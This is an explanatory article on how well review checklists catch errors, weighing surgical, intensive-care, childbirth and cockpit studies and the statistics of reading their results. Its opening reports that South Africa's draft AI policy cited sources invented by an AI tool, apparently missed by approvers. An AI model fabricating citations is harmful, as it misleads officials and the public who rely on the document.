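# Review checklists and structured review methods: what tests show about catching errors

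## What a review checklist is and how its effect is measured

A review checklist is a fixed list of items that a person must confirm, perform or answer before work proceeds. Pilots run through one before take-off, and surgical teams do so before the first incision. Auditors, journal referees and intelligence analysts also use lists or set procedures. These tools are meant to help people catch errors they would otherwise miss. Researchers have tested them in several professions, and the results depend heavily on the kind of tool and on what the researchers measured.

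An approver particularly needs such help, because they must sign off a document that someone or something else drafted and that they cannot fully verify. In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national policy on artificial intelligence because its reference list contained sources that do not exist. Cabinet had approved the draft, and the entry in the Government Gazette carried Malatsi's signature, according to Daily Maverick's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* (2026). One citation attributed a nonexistent paper to a real law journal and a plausible author's name. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that a civil rights group counted at least six invented sources among the 67. The minister later told Parliament that his department had caught them only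 after the press did, according to iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*.

A source check, which means comparing a claim with the document it rests on, would have exposed any of the six. But an approver with little time checks only a sample. If exactly six of the 67 were fake, someone who opened five at random had a 62 percent chance of finding only genuine ones. Opening twenty would have cut that chance to about 11 percent.

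### Kinds of tool

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a report for NASA by Degani and Wiener (1990), describes the two main ways pilots use a checklist. With a "do-list", one pilot reads out an item, the other sets the control and announces its new state, and the crew moves to the next line. In the "challenge-response" method, the crew first sets up the aircraft from memory and other habits, and then one pilot reads the list while both verify that each critical item is in the right position. The list therefore backs up the earlier set-up, and the pilots back up each other. A do-list lacks the first safeguard, and Degani and Wiener warn that a mistake can easily go unnoticed once something interrupts the sequence.

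The same division exists in medicine under other names. In *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues (2023) call the two modes Read-Do and Do-Confirm. They add a third, Sampling, in which someone consults the list for a single fact, such as a dose.

An approver nearly always works in Do-Confirm mode, because the draft is written before the checklist comes out. This is less like a cockpit check than it seems, because a pilot who confirms the flap setting took part in the set-up and can look at the lever. An approver confirming that "all citations have been verified" took no part in the verification and sees only the draft unless he or she opens the sources.

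Checklists also differ in what they cover. A content checklist lists specific things to look for in the material, such as features of a heart tracing. A process checklist contains questions about the reviewer's own reasoning. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes one called TWED (threat, what else, evidence, dispositional factors), which prompts doctors to question their initial diagnosis. For a policy draft, "does each cited article exist?" belongs on a content checklist and "what else could explain these figures?" on a process checklist.

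Some questionnaires end in a rating. Financial auditors, for example, answer questions about warning signs, known as red flags, and then rate the risk of fraud. Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, distinguish generic questionnaires from ones that auditors tailor to the client. They also distinguish auditors who combine the answers using their own judgment from those who rely on a formal model. The rating helps only if a high score leads the auditor to test more, or to test different things.

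Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for weighing evidence and hypotheses, used mainly in intelligence work. For instance, an analyst may list several rival explanations and mark each piece of evidence as for or against each one. In assigned challenge, of which devil's advocacy is the familiar example, a group has one member argue against the favoured conclusion, whatever that member privately thinks. Both methods test the conclusion more than the details. A devil's advocate could argue well against South Africa's draft policy without discovering that Müller Schmidt's article was fabricated.

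### From the form to the result

A reviewer can complete a checklist form without improving the outcome. Before the outcome can improve, the reviewer has to perform the item and notice the error it should expose, and someone then has to correct that error.

Some invented numbers show how much can go missing on the way. Suppose that 1,000 drafts contain one error each, and that a checklist has an item aimed at exactly that error. Reviewers tick the item on every form but really perform it on 600 drafts. They notice the error in half of those, which makes 300. The drafters correct 55 percent of the errors that reviewers point out, which makes 165. As a formula:

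0.6 performed × 0.5 noticed × 0.55 corrected = 0.165 of errors removed

The paperwork shows full compliance, but 835 of the 1,000 errors remain. Even the removal rate of 0.165 may overstate the checklist's effect, because reviewers without one would also have caught some errors. If they would have removed 100, the checklist accounts for 65 of the 165 removed.

Even if enforcement made every reviewer perform the item every time, the share of errors removed would rise only to 0.275, because reviewers would still miss half of the errors and leave almost half of the others uncorrected.

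In *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, observers found that surgical teams read out a checklist item 86 percent of the time on average but visually checked it only 41 percent of the time. During the pause just before surgery, staff read out the patient's identity in 97 percent of cases and visually checked it in 45 percent. This is why recorded compliance, the share of checklists that the paperwork shows as completed, has to be separated from observed compliance, the share of items that an observer sees performed. When the two differ widely, the result is called decoupling, which means that an organisation keeps a formal procedure but does its real work separately from it.

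The effect shrinks again at the last step, from corrected errors to outcomes. Lilford, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating policy and service interventions*, use a model of health care as a chain from structure through process to outcome. They observe that a change in outcomes can never be bigger than the change in the errors behind them, and is usually much smaller, because bad outcomes have other causes. If errors of this kind cause a quarter of all bad decisions in the invented example, removing 16.5 percent of the errors prevents about 4 percent of the bad decisions (0.25 × 0.165 = 0.041).

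A change this small is hard to detect. Lilford and colleagues compared how many cases a simple study needs to detect better compliance and how many it needs to detect the resulting change in patients. The study of outcomes must be about four times as large even if every bad outcome stems from the error, and more than 200 times as large if a quarter of them do.

Researchers therefore often measure an early step instead of the outcome. This is reasonable if someone has already shown that the early step leads to the outcome, but otherwise it proves little about outcomes. Measuring the steps in between can also help explain a disappointing result. *Improving Comparative Effectiveness Research of Complex Health Interventions* advises investigators to find out whether such a result means that staff never carried out the core of the intervention or that they did and it had little effect. A checklist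 that staff didn't use needs a different remedy from one they used properly but that failed to catch errors.

### Detection rate and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. A false alarm is a correct item that the reviewer marks as wrong. Neither figure means much alone, because a reviewer who marks every sentence as wrong has a perfect detection rate.

In an invented example, a report contains 100 claims, 10 of them false. Reviewer A marks 35 claims, 8 of which are false. Reviewer B marks 8 claims, 6 of which are false.

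| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims found, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| True claims marked as wrong, out of 90 | 27 | 2 |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 2% |
| Share of marks that are right | 23% | 75% |

A is better at detecting errors, but whoever follows up A's marks will find three out of four groundless and may reasonably stop checking them carefully. Which reviewer an approver should prefer depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much work it takes to check a false one. A study that reports only the errors caught doesn't give enough information to choose. The same problem applies to checklists. A list that raises detection from 60 to 80 percent could be helping the reviewer recognize errors, or just making the reviewer more suspicious of everything.

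Dryver and colleagues planned a count of this kind for a study in a Swedish emergency department. After the team treats the patient, a nurse reads out a checklist and records anything the team does because of it. Three specialists grade each intervention as indicated, neutral or not indicated, without knowing whether it came before or after the checklist. The plan counts a needless scan as harm caused by the checklist, which most evaluations don't attempt. But the investigators consider the checklist worthwhile if at least 10 percent of the added interventions are indicated, which is a low bar because up to 90 percent could be neutral or needless. The count also can't give a detection rate, because the graded cases are only those in which the checklist prompted some action. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were to find, which is why some researchers plant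 errors in a document.

### What different studies can show

In the simplest design, the before-and-after comparison, researchers count errors or deaths for some months, introduce the checklist, and count again. This is inexpensive and lets them study real work, but the checklist is seldom the only thing that changed. New staff may have arrived, training may have come with the checklist, or the error rate may already have been falling. As Lilford and colleagues note, moderate biases of this sort matter more when the difference is small, and checklist effects on outcomes tend to be small.

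A randomised trial removes most of this difficulty. Chance decides who works with the list, so there is no other systematic difference between the groups, and both work during the same period. Many checklist trials take place in simulations. Dryver and colleagues describe one in which real resuscitation teams handled eight simulated crises. The teams performed a median of 86 percent of key interventions with access to a checklist and 39 percent without. The difference is very large, but it concerns only the first step of the chain, and the teams knew they were in an exercise with no patient involved.

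On a real ward, colleagues talk to each other, and a nurse who uses the checklist on Monday will remember it on Tuesday, when she is supposed to work without it. A cluster randomised trial avoids this by assigning whole groups, such as hospitals, to work with or without the checklist. But patients in one hospital resemble each other, as Lee, Middleton and Mahar (2024) explain in *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, so each extra patient from the same hospital adds less information. To correct for this, researchers usually divide the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With 20 hospitals of 50 patients each and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. Readers therefore need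 the number of hospitals as well as the number of patients to judge how much evidence a trial provides.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster starts without the checklist, and the clusters switch to it in random order until all of them use it. Managers like the design because every cluster eventually gets the checklist. Lee and colleagues cite a surgical improvement programme that reached 15 geographical clusters one after another, over 17 periods of five weeks. Because periods with the checklist tend to come later than periods without it, any general improvement over time can be mistaken for an effect of the checklist unless the analysis adjusts for it. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* nonetheless rates the design above most non-randomised evaluations. The most trustworthy comparison is within the same period, between clusters that have switched and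 clusters that have not, because it keeps the benefit of randomisation.

### How to read a null result

Several of the best checklist studies found no statistically significant effect. By convention, this means the P value was above 0.05, which means that if the checklist had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one more than 5 percent of the time. The checklist may still have had an effect.

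*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They declared the treatments equally effective, but their 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman also cites 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a statistically significant effect, but all 24 combined showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths.

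Null results can still be informative. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, examined 169 non-significant results from trials in leading medical journals. For each, they computed a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit "no effect" than the effect the investigators had planned to detect. The ratio exceeded 100 in 52 percent of cases, which is very strong support for "no effect" over the planned one.

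The planned effect does a lot of work in that comparison. When "no effect" means zero, the formula that Perneger and Gayet-Ageron use reduces to

ln(LR) = *A*²/2 − *zA*

where *z* is the observed effect and *A* the planned effect, both in units of the standard error. Suppose that a trial planned to find a 10-point rise in the detection rate and observed a rise of 1 point, with a standard error of 3 points. The likelihood ratio is then about 85 in favour of no effect. Against a true rise of 3 points, the same data give a ratio of about 1.2, which is next to nothing. The confidence interval, from about −5 to +7 points, tells the same story. The trial has all but ruled out the large gain and left the modest one open.

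For outcomes such as death, studies may never settle whether a checklist brings a modest gain. Lilford and colleagues consider a hospital where 10 percent of patients die and a safety measure that would save two lives per 1,000 admissions. A simple before-and-after study would need 700,000 patients to detect that effect. The measure in their example is a computer system that costs £200 per patient, and saving two lives per 1,000 would justify that cost. A paper checklist costs far less, so an even smaller benefit could justify it, and detecting that benefit would take an even larger study.

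## Surgical, intensive-care and childbirth checklists: effects on patients

The largest studies of checklists were done in hospitals, and a few of the surgical studies were big enough to look for a change in deaths. Most of the surgical studies concern the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. The team goes through its 19 items aloud at three pauses.

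The first pause, "sign in", comes before the anaesthetic. The nurse and the anaesthetist confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the procedure and the site of the operation. They also check allergies, the airway, the risk of heavy bleeding and the blood-oxygen monitor. At "time out", just before the first incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role and confirms the patient and procedure again. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each state their concerns. The team also checks that the patient received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display. At "sign out", before the patient leaves, the nurse names the procedure aloud and confirms the needle and sponge counts and the label on any specimen. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

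Some of these items confirm a step that someone should already have taken, such as giving the antibiotic. Others, such as the introductions, are steps in themselves, and many teams never took them before they used the checklist. This makes it hard to say exactly what a study of the checklist is testing.

### The eight-hospital study

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist at hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. It followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. Major complications, including deaths, fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. Both differences were statistically significant, but the well-known halving of deaths is based on only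 about 56 deaths before and 32 after.

This was a before-and-after comparison. Haynes and colleagues argue that a slow general improvement can't explain the result, because the study took less than a year and the mix of patients stayed much the same. That argument is fair, but it doesn't cover other changes introduced along with the checklist. Each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its management. The investigators told each local team where its care had fallen short in the first phase before asking it to introduce the checklist. Three hospitals also switched from giving antibiotics on the ward, where delays were common, to giving them in the operating room.

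Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The results didn't depend on whether a data collector was in the room, but staff could have known about the study either way.

Haynes and colleagues recorded whether teams performed six basic safety steps, including the airway check, timely antibiotics and the sponge count. If the list works by reminding people of steps, complications should fall most where the steps improved most. The figures for the eight hospitals don't follow that pattern:

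| Hospital | All six steps performed, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

Hospital 1 already performed the six steps on nearly every patient, yet its complications fell by 40 percent. The cause must be something the investigators didn't measure, or something other than the checklist. The improvement at Hospital 5 is easier to explain. Its score for completing all six steps stayed at zero because staff hardly ever did the airway check, but the share of patients given timely antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 percent. Wound infections there fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent, and a reminder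 about antibiotics could plausibly account for much of that drop.

### Ontario

Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide checklist programme within weeks of publication, and Ontario required its hospitals to report their checklist use publicly from July 2010. In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked every acute-care hospital in the province when it had adopted a checklist, then compared surgical outcomes in the three months before that date with those in the three months after. The comparison covered 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 procedures. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

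The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the risk afterwards divided by the risk before. The lower end of the interval would mean that the checklist prevented a fifth of deaths, or about 150 among the 106,370 procedures that followed adoption, and the upper end would mean about 23 extra deaths. The drop in the eight-hospital study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.53, far below this range.

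If nothing else changed between the two periods, the likelihood ratio from the previous section shows that the Ontario data fit a 10 percent reduction in deaths almost three times as well as they fit no effect. They fit no effect about two and a half times as well as they fit a 20 percent reduction. The Ontario data are therefore strong evidence against a halving of deaths but no evidence against a small benefit. For complications, the interval ran from 0.90 to 1.03, which allows a reduction of at most 10 percent, compared with the 36 percent reduction in the eight hospitals.

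O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016) studied children's operations in the same province and found no improvement either. The complication rate was 4.08 percent before the checklist and 4.12 percent after.

According to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, wrote in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". Nearly all of the hospitals claimed compliance close to 100 percent, and Leape didn't believe them, since observers elsewhere had found much lower rates. He may well be right, but the study tested what happens when a government makes checklists compulsory, and one possible result is that hospitals complete the paperwork without using the checklist. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, a reply published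 later in 2014, Urbach and colleagues complain that few critics considered that the list might be less effective than the early studies suggested. They have a point, because no study could show that the list has little effect if every bad result is blamed on the hospitals.

Leape also thought three months was too short for a benefit to appear. This objection is weaker, because the eight-hospital study was hardly longer. Haynes and colleagues began collecting data in the first week of checklist use and aimed to finish each phase in under three months, although three hospitals needed up to three months more. If their patients could benefit that soon, Ontario's could have too. Defenders of the checklist have to argue that the eight hospitals introduced it better. That is possible, but 97 of the Ontario hospitals reported some special training or programme of their own.

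Ontario's low starting death rate is a better explanation. In its summary of the Ontario study, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes that the province's rates before the checklist were similar to the rates earlier studies reported after checklists were introduced. It suggests that checklists may do little once complications are rare enough. The eight-hospital data fit this reasonably well for deaths. Most of the overall drop came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, they fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which was not statistically significant. Complications, however, fell significantly in both groups.

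Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande, who had led the WHO project together, made a related argument in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate with Urbach and his fellow surgeon Justin Dimick. They noted that Ontario's figures included many minor operations, such as eye surgery, in which hardly anyone dies. Including these operations dilutes any effect on deaths. Urbach and colleagues had also analysed inpatients and emergencies separately and found no significant benefit, although a modest benefit is harder to detect in smaller groups.

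Urbach and colleagues stress that none of the 101 hospitals had a significant fall in deaths, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The average hospital did about 1,080 procedures in three months, with about eight deaths, so even a real halving of deaths would usually not be statistically significant.

The two sides in the 2019 debate also disagreed about the places where deaths did fall. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22 percent at hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme with coaching and team training, but not at other hospitals in the state. Urbach and Dimick reply that there was no statewide effect, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from the rest in many ways. Haynes and Gawande largely concede this, but maintain that motivated teams still need a tool. They also cite Scotland, where surgical deaths fell by 39 percent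 during a national safety programme that included the checklist. Deaths among patients who had no operation didn't fall in the same way. This makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, but the comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the surgical programme.

### The Norwegian trial

A controlled trial avoids some of these problems. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010. The clusters were five surgical specialties, three in a large teaching hospital and two in a smaller one. After three months without the checklist, the specialties started using it at intervals of three to four weeks.

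Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, and the average hospital stay fell from 7.8 to 7.0 days. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but this change was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.2 percentage points more deaths to 1.3 points fewer. In the smaller hospital, deaths fell from 1.9 to 0.2 percent, but those rates represent roughly a dozen deaths before and one after.

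The figure of 11.5 percent leaves out 820 of the 3,083 operations because the team did not complete the checklist. Urbach and Dimick object to this exclusion. It is a flaw because teams tend to skip checklists in emergencies, where patients are more likely to die or have complications, so removing these operations from only the checklist group makes the checklist look more effective. But Haugen and colleagues also report a rate of 12.4 percent for all 3,083 operations, so the exclusions account for only 0.9 points of the 8.4-point reduction.

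The mix of patients also changed. Orthopaedic operations, which have few complications, made up 33 percent of operations before the checklist and 55 percent after. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency, the patients' health and the date, and still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist. Among operations with the checklist, this comparison again includes only those where it was fully completed.

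A bigger worry is that the study had only five clusters. Haugen and colleagues did not calculate the correlation within them because they considered it unimportant in this design, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The outcome data came from codes that surgeons and ward doctors entered when patients went home. The investigators didn't tell them which outcomes the study would use, but surgeons knew whether their teams had started using a checklist.

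The Norwegian trial is still better evidence than any of the before-and-after studies that the checklist can reduce complications when hospitals put effort into introducing it. The trial doesn't reliably show how large the reduction is, and it remains uncertain whether the checklist reduces deaths.

### Intensive care and childbirth

Two larger randomised trials outside surgery found no benefit to patients, for what look like different reasons.

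The first took place in 118 Brazilian intensive-care units in 2014. The American College of Cardiology's *Use of Care Process Checklists May Not Result in Quality Improvement* (2016) describes the programme. On daily rounds, staff went through a checklist and agreed on goals for each patient, and a clinician prompted them to follow through. The checklist covered 11 aspects of care, such as reducing sedation, detecting severe infection and testing whether a patient could breathe without the ventilator. Investigators randomised whole units, with 3,327 patients in the programme and 3,434 in routine care.

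The Hospitalist reports that deaths in hospital did not differ. It lists the trial's limited success in changing care and its short period of about six months among the weaknesses. The checklist therefore seems to have failed at the early step of changing care, so the result is little guide to what would happen if care really changed.

The BetterBirth trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh is more troubling for checklists, because there practice did change. Semrau and colleagues (2017) randomised 120 health facilities to use the WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist with months of coaching, or to carry on as usual. Observers watched a sample of births and counted how many essential practices, such as hand hygiene, the attendants performed. The results for practice and for patients were:

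| | With checklist and coaching | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Essential practices performed, after 2 months | 72.8% | 41.7% |
| Essential practices performed, after 12 months | 61.7% | 43.9% |
| Death of mother or baby, or severe complication in the mother, within 7 days | 15.1% | 15.3% |

The trial followed more than 157,000 mothers and their babies, but because it randomised whole facilities, the confidence interval still ran from 17 percent fewer bad outcomes to 18 percent more. A modest benefit is still possible, but the trial shows that observed practice can improve by 31 percentage points with almost no change in outcomes. The practices that improved may not be the ones that most affect whether a baby lives, or the facilities may have lacked the skills and equipment to deal with the problems that attendants found. The gain in practice also shrank to 18 points by the twelfth month,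 after the coaching had ended.

A hospital that saw only the first row of this table would think its checklist a great success.

### How a checklist might work

When a checklist helps patients, there are three main possible explanations. The list may remind people of steps they would otherwise forget. It may get the team talking, so that a nurse who notices a problem is more willing to mention it. Or the benefit may come from other changes made at the same time, such as training, feedback and attention from management. An approver who reviews a document alone would still get the reminders from a checklist, but not the conversation unless someone arranged it.

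The cleanest evidence that reminders help comes from simulation. As HealthDay reported in 2013, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues had 17 operating-room teams manage 106 simulated emergencies, half with a set of crisis checklists and half from memory, assigned at random. Teams missed 6 percent of lifesaving steps with the lists and 23 percent without, and every team did better with them. Because each team worked under both conditions, differences in skill or safety culture between teams can't explain the gap. However, the lists may have helped teams coordinate as well as remember, and a simulation can't measure effects on patients. The results also may not carry over to the WHO checklist, which mostly covers things that teams do every day, because memory is most likely to fail in emergencies that a team sees once in several years.

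Weiser and Haynes (2018) put more weight on better communication and a culture of safety, which they consider an important part of how the checklist works. In South Carolina, the hospitals whose staff reported the largest improvements in teamwork also had the largest falls in deaths. That fits the theory, but a hospital that was getting better in general would improve on both. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues surveyed staff during their trial and did not find the improvement in safety culture they expected, although teams said the checklist helped them handle complex situations.

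The Norwegian data allow a more direct test of the reminder theory, because staff in three specialties at the larger hospital had routinely recorded some of the steps on the list. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues went back to these specialties in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (2019). After the checklist was introduced, the share of patients who got antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5 to 63.1 percent, and the use of forced-air warming blankets, which keep patients from getting cold, rose from 35.3 to 42.4 percent. Surgical infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 percent.

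The improvements in care that Haugen and colleagues measured are much too small to explain the whole fall in infections, although they conclude that better care processes led to better outcomes. In their analysis, antibiotics before the incision cut the odds of infection by 46 percent. If that is the true effect, giving them to another 8.6 percent of patients would lower the infection rate from 7.4 to about 7.0 percent. Adding the blankets, at the very large effect given in the paper's summary, would lower it to about 6.5 percent, leaving roughly three quarters of the fall unexplained. In the paper's own statistical model, too, most of the checklist's apparent effect on infections remained after adjustment for these steps. Other checklist items, for which the hospital had no records, could explain some of the rest.

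In 256 operations the team used no part of the checklist, although its specialty had adopted it. These patients received timely antibiotics and warming blankets less often than patients had before the checklist existed. Yet only 3.9 percent of them got infections, close to the 3.3 percent among patients whose teams completed the whole list. The group had just ten infections, so this may be due to chance. Something else in the hospital may also have been reducing infections, or the mix of patients may have differed. Breathing complications, by contrast, stayed at 7.8 percent where teams skipped the list and fell to 3.4 percent where teams completed it. The list may have worked, or teams may have skipped it when patients were sicker.

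The Norwegian study involved much more than the checklist. Researchers gave advice in the operating rooms, met with the surgical teams after two weeks and again after two months, and put up posters outside the operating rooms showing how often staff completed the checklist. The Norwegian result therefore reflects the combined effect of the checklist and these measures, just as the Indian result reflects a checklist with coaching and the Brazilian result reflects a checklist with goals and prompting.

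None of these patient trials compared the checklist with the same training, feedback and pauses without a list. Separating their effects would take at least four groups of hospitals: one with the list alone, one with the training and pauses alone, one with both and one with neither. Measuring missed steps and complications instead of deaths would keep such a trial to a manageable size. The trial would also have to take place where the checklist isn't yet compulsory. Haugen and colleagues noted in 2015 that researchers could no longer find comparison hospitals in countries such as the United Kingdom, where the list was already national policy.

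## Airline cockpit checklists: what observers saw in normal flights

On routine flights, airline crews mostly use the challenge-response method, in which they set up the cockpit from memory and then check their work against a checklist. During the set-up, they work across the panels in a fixed order that pilots call a flow. The monitoring pilot, who isn't flying, usually reads out each checklist item. The flying pilot looks at the control or gauge and gives a standard answer, and the monitoring pilot looks as well. For example, the answer to "landing gear" is "down, three green", which refers to the three lights that show the gear has locked.

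The checklist usually has fewer items than the flow. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes an airline where the flow before landing includes turning on the seat-belt sign, checking the cabin pressure and scanning the flight instruments for failure flags. The checklist repeats the first two but not the scan, so a pilot who skips the flow and uses only the checklist will miss it.

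The airlines' safety record doesn't show how much checklists contribute, because airlines also have simulators, automatic warnings, air traffic controllers and a second pilot. Advocates of checklists in other professions still often cite aviation as the model, because airlines have used checklists for decades and rarely crash. Accident investigations give more specific evidence. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 whose main cause was crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and didn't catch the omission when they ran the checklist. These accidents show how much a missed check can matter, but not how often checklists work, because a crew that catches a forgotten item takes off normally and nobody investigates.

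The evidence in Dismukes and Berman's 2010 report is observational, but it comes from ordinary flights rather than accidents. The report includes no controlled comparison of similar crews flying with and without a checklist, or with two versions of one. Dismukes and Berman also couldn't compare paper checklists with electronic ones, because only one of the flights they observed had an electronic checklist. They write that checklists have developed largely by trial and error and that few studies have tested the assumptions behind their design.

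### Sixty flights

Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines from the spare cockpit seat. He studied the manual for each aircraft type beforehand and noted every deviation from it that he could see. Dismukes and Berman don't call all of these deviations errors, because some were sensible. For example, a pilot listening to a controller may be right to delay a routine callout.

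Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38. Of these, 194 involved checklist use, 391 involved monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft and of what the other pilot is doing), and 314 involved primary procedures, such as navigating, talking to controllers and setting up the aircraft's systems.

Only 161 of the deviations, or 18 percent, were caught by anyone. The rate was 35 percent for primary procedures, 14 percent for checklists and 6 percent for monitoring. The pilots caught 129 of the deviations, or 14 percent, while controllers caught 17 and Berman caught 11.

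The 14 percent for checklists is the share of mistakes in *using* checklists that someone caught. The study doesn't give the share of errors that checklists caught. The closest figure is for systems that a pilot had set wrongly, where someone caught 32 of the 62 errors. However, some of those settings were not on a checklist, and a pilot could have noticed the problem without one.

Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 percent of the first officer's deviations, while first officers who were monitoring caught only 12.1 percent of the captain's. The totals were almost the same, 64 for captains and 65 for first officers, partly because first officers did the monitoring on 37 of the 60 flights. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or noticed them and kept quiet. Simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite suggest that keeping quiet is part of the reason.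 In those studies, first officers tended to hint at a problem where captains gave orders, and they were less likely to speak up if doing so would embarrass the captain. Captains and first officers both most often said they had kept quiet because the error was too minor to mention.

In some of the more serious cases Berman observed, pilots stayed silent about an approach that should have been abandoned. Airlines set a height, typically 500 or 1,000 feet, by which the aircraft must have the right speed, path and settings for landing, or the crew must abandon the approach. Nine of the 60 flights did not meet these requirements at the final height, and eight of those crews landed anyway. All eight had the aircraft under proper control before touchdown, one of them only at 200 feet.

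### Is 18 percent a low catch rate?

Dismukes and Berman cite two studies by other researchers that found higher rates. Crews caught 36 percent of errors in an earlier study of airline safety audits, and detected and dealt with 63 percent in a simulator study. Dismukes and Berman attribute the gap to the fact that a simulator doesn't reproduce all the pressures of a real flight, and to Berman's deliberate recording of trivial deviations that most auditors would ignore.

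The second reason probably explains much of the difference from the audits. Audit observers recorded an average of 1.84 errors per flight, compared with 15 in Berman's study. If crews caught 36 percent of those 1.84 errors, they caught about 0.7 per flight, while someone caught 2.7 per flight in Berman's study. The audited crews' catch rate was twice as high, but observers saw them catch only about a quarter as many errors. A catch rate depends heavily on what the observer counts as an error, so none of the three figures can be taken as the normal rate for a cockpit.

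Crews performed the great majority of checks properly. The report gives a total of 197 challenges and responses in the checklists for one aircraft type at one airline. At the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, that is about 1.6 deviations for every 100 challenges and responses. Dismukes and Berman put the rate lower, at "probably well under one percent", because they count each way a pilot can get an item wrong as a separate opportunity for error.

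The researchers also traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. Of these, 460 (89 percent) had no visible effect except to weaken a safeguard. Another 12 led to further errors, and 44 put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or a wrongly set system, which the crew had to detect and correct. Dismukes and Berman conclude that the overlapping safeguards work fairly well.

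That seems right for the airline system as a whole, but neither figure is much evidence of how well the checks catch errors. Nearly every switch is already in the right position when a pilot checks it, so most careless checks do no harm. The checks matter on the rare occasion when a switch is wrong, and crews did much worse then, leaving 30 of the 62 wrongly set systems uncorrected. There was also more than one undesired state per flight, 44 in all.

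Berman was the study's only observer, so nobody could test whether a second would have recorded the same things. He judged whether pilots were looking at an item from the direction of their heads. He noted more checklist and procedural deviations on the aircraft he knew best. The crews knew he was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual.

### Answering without looking

The 194 checklist deviations fell into six types:

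| Deviation | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the flow and set items while reading the list | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Left out an item, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Didn't start the list | 13 | 10 |

Pilots usually noticed when a whole checklist was missing, but they almost never objected when someone ran the list in a way that removed its protection. For example, when a crew skips the flow (setting the switches from memory before reading the checklist), they check each switch once instead of twice, though they still read every item and give every answer.

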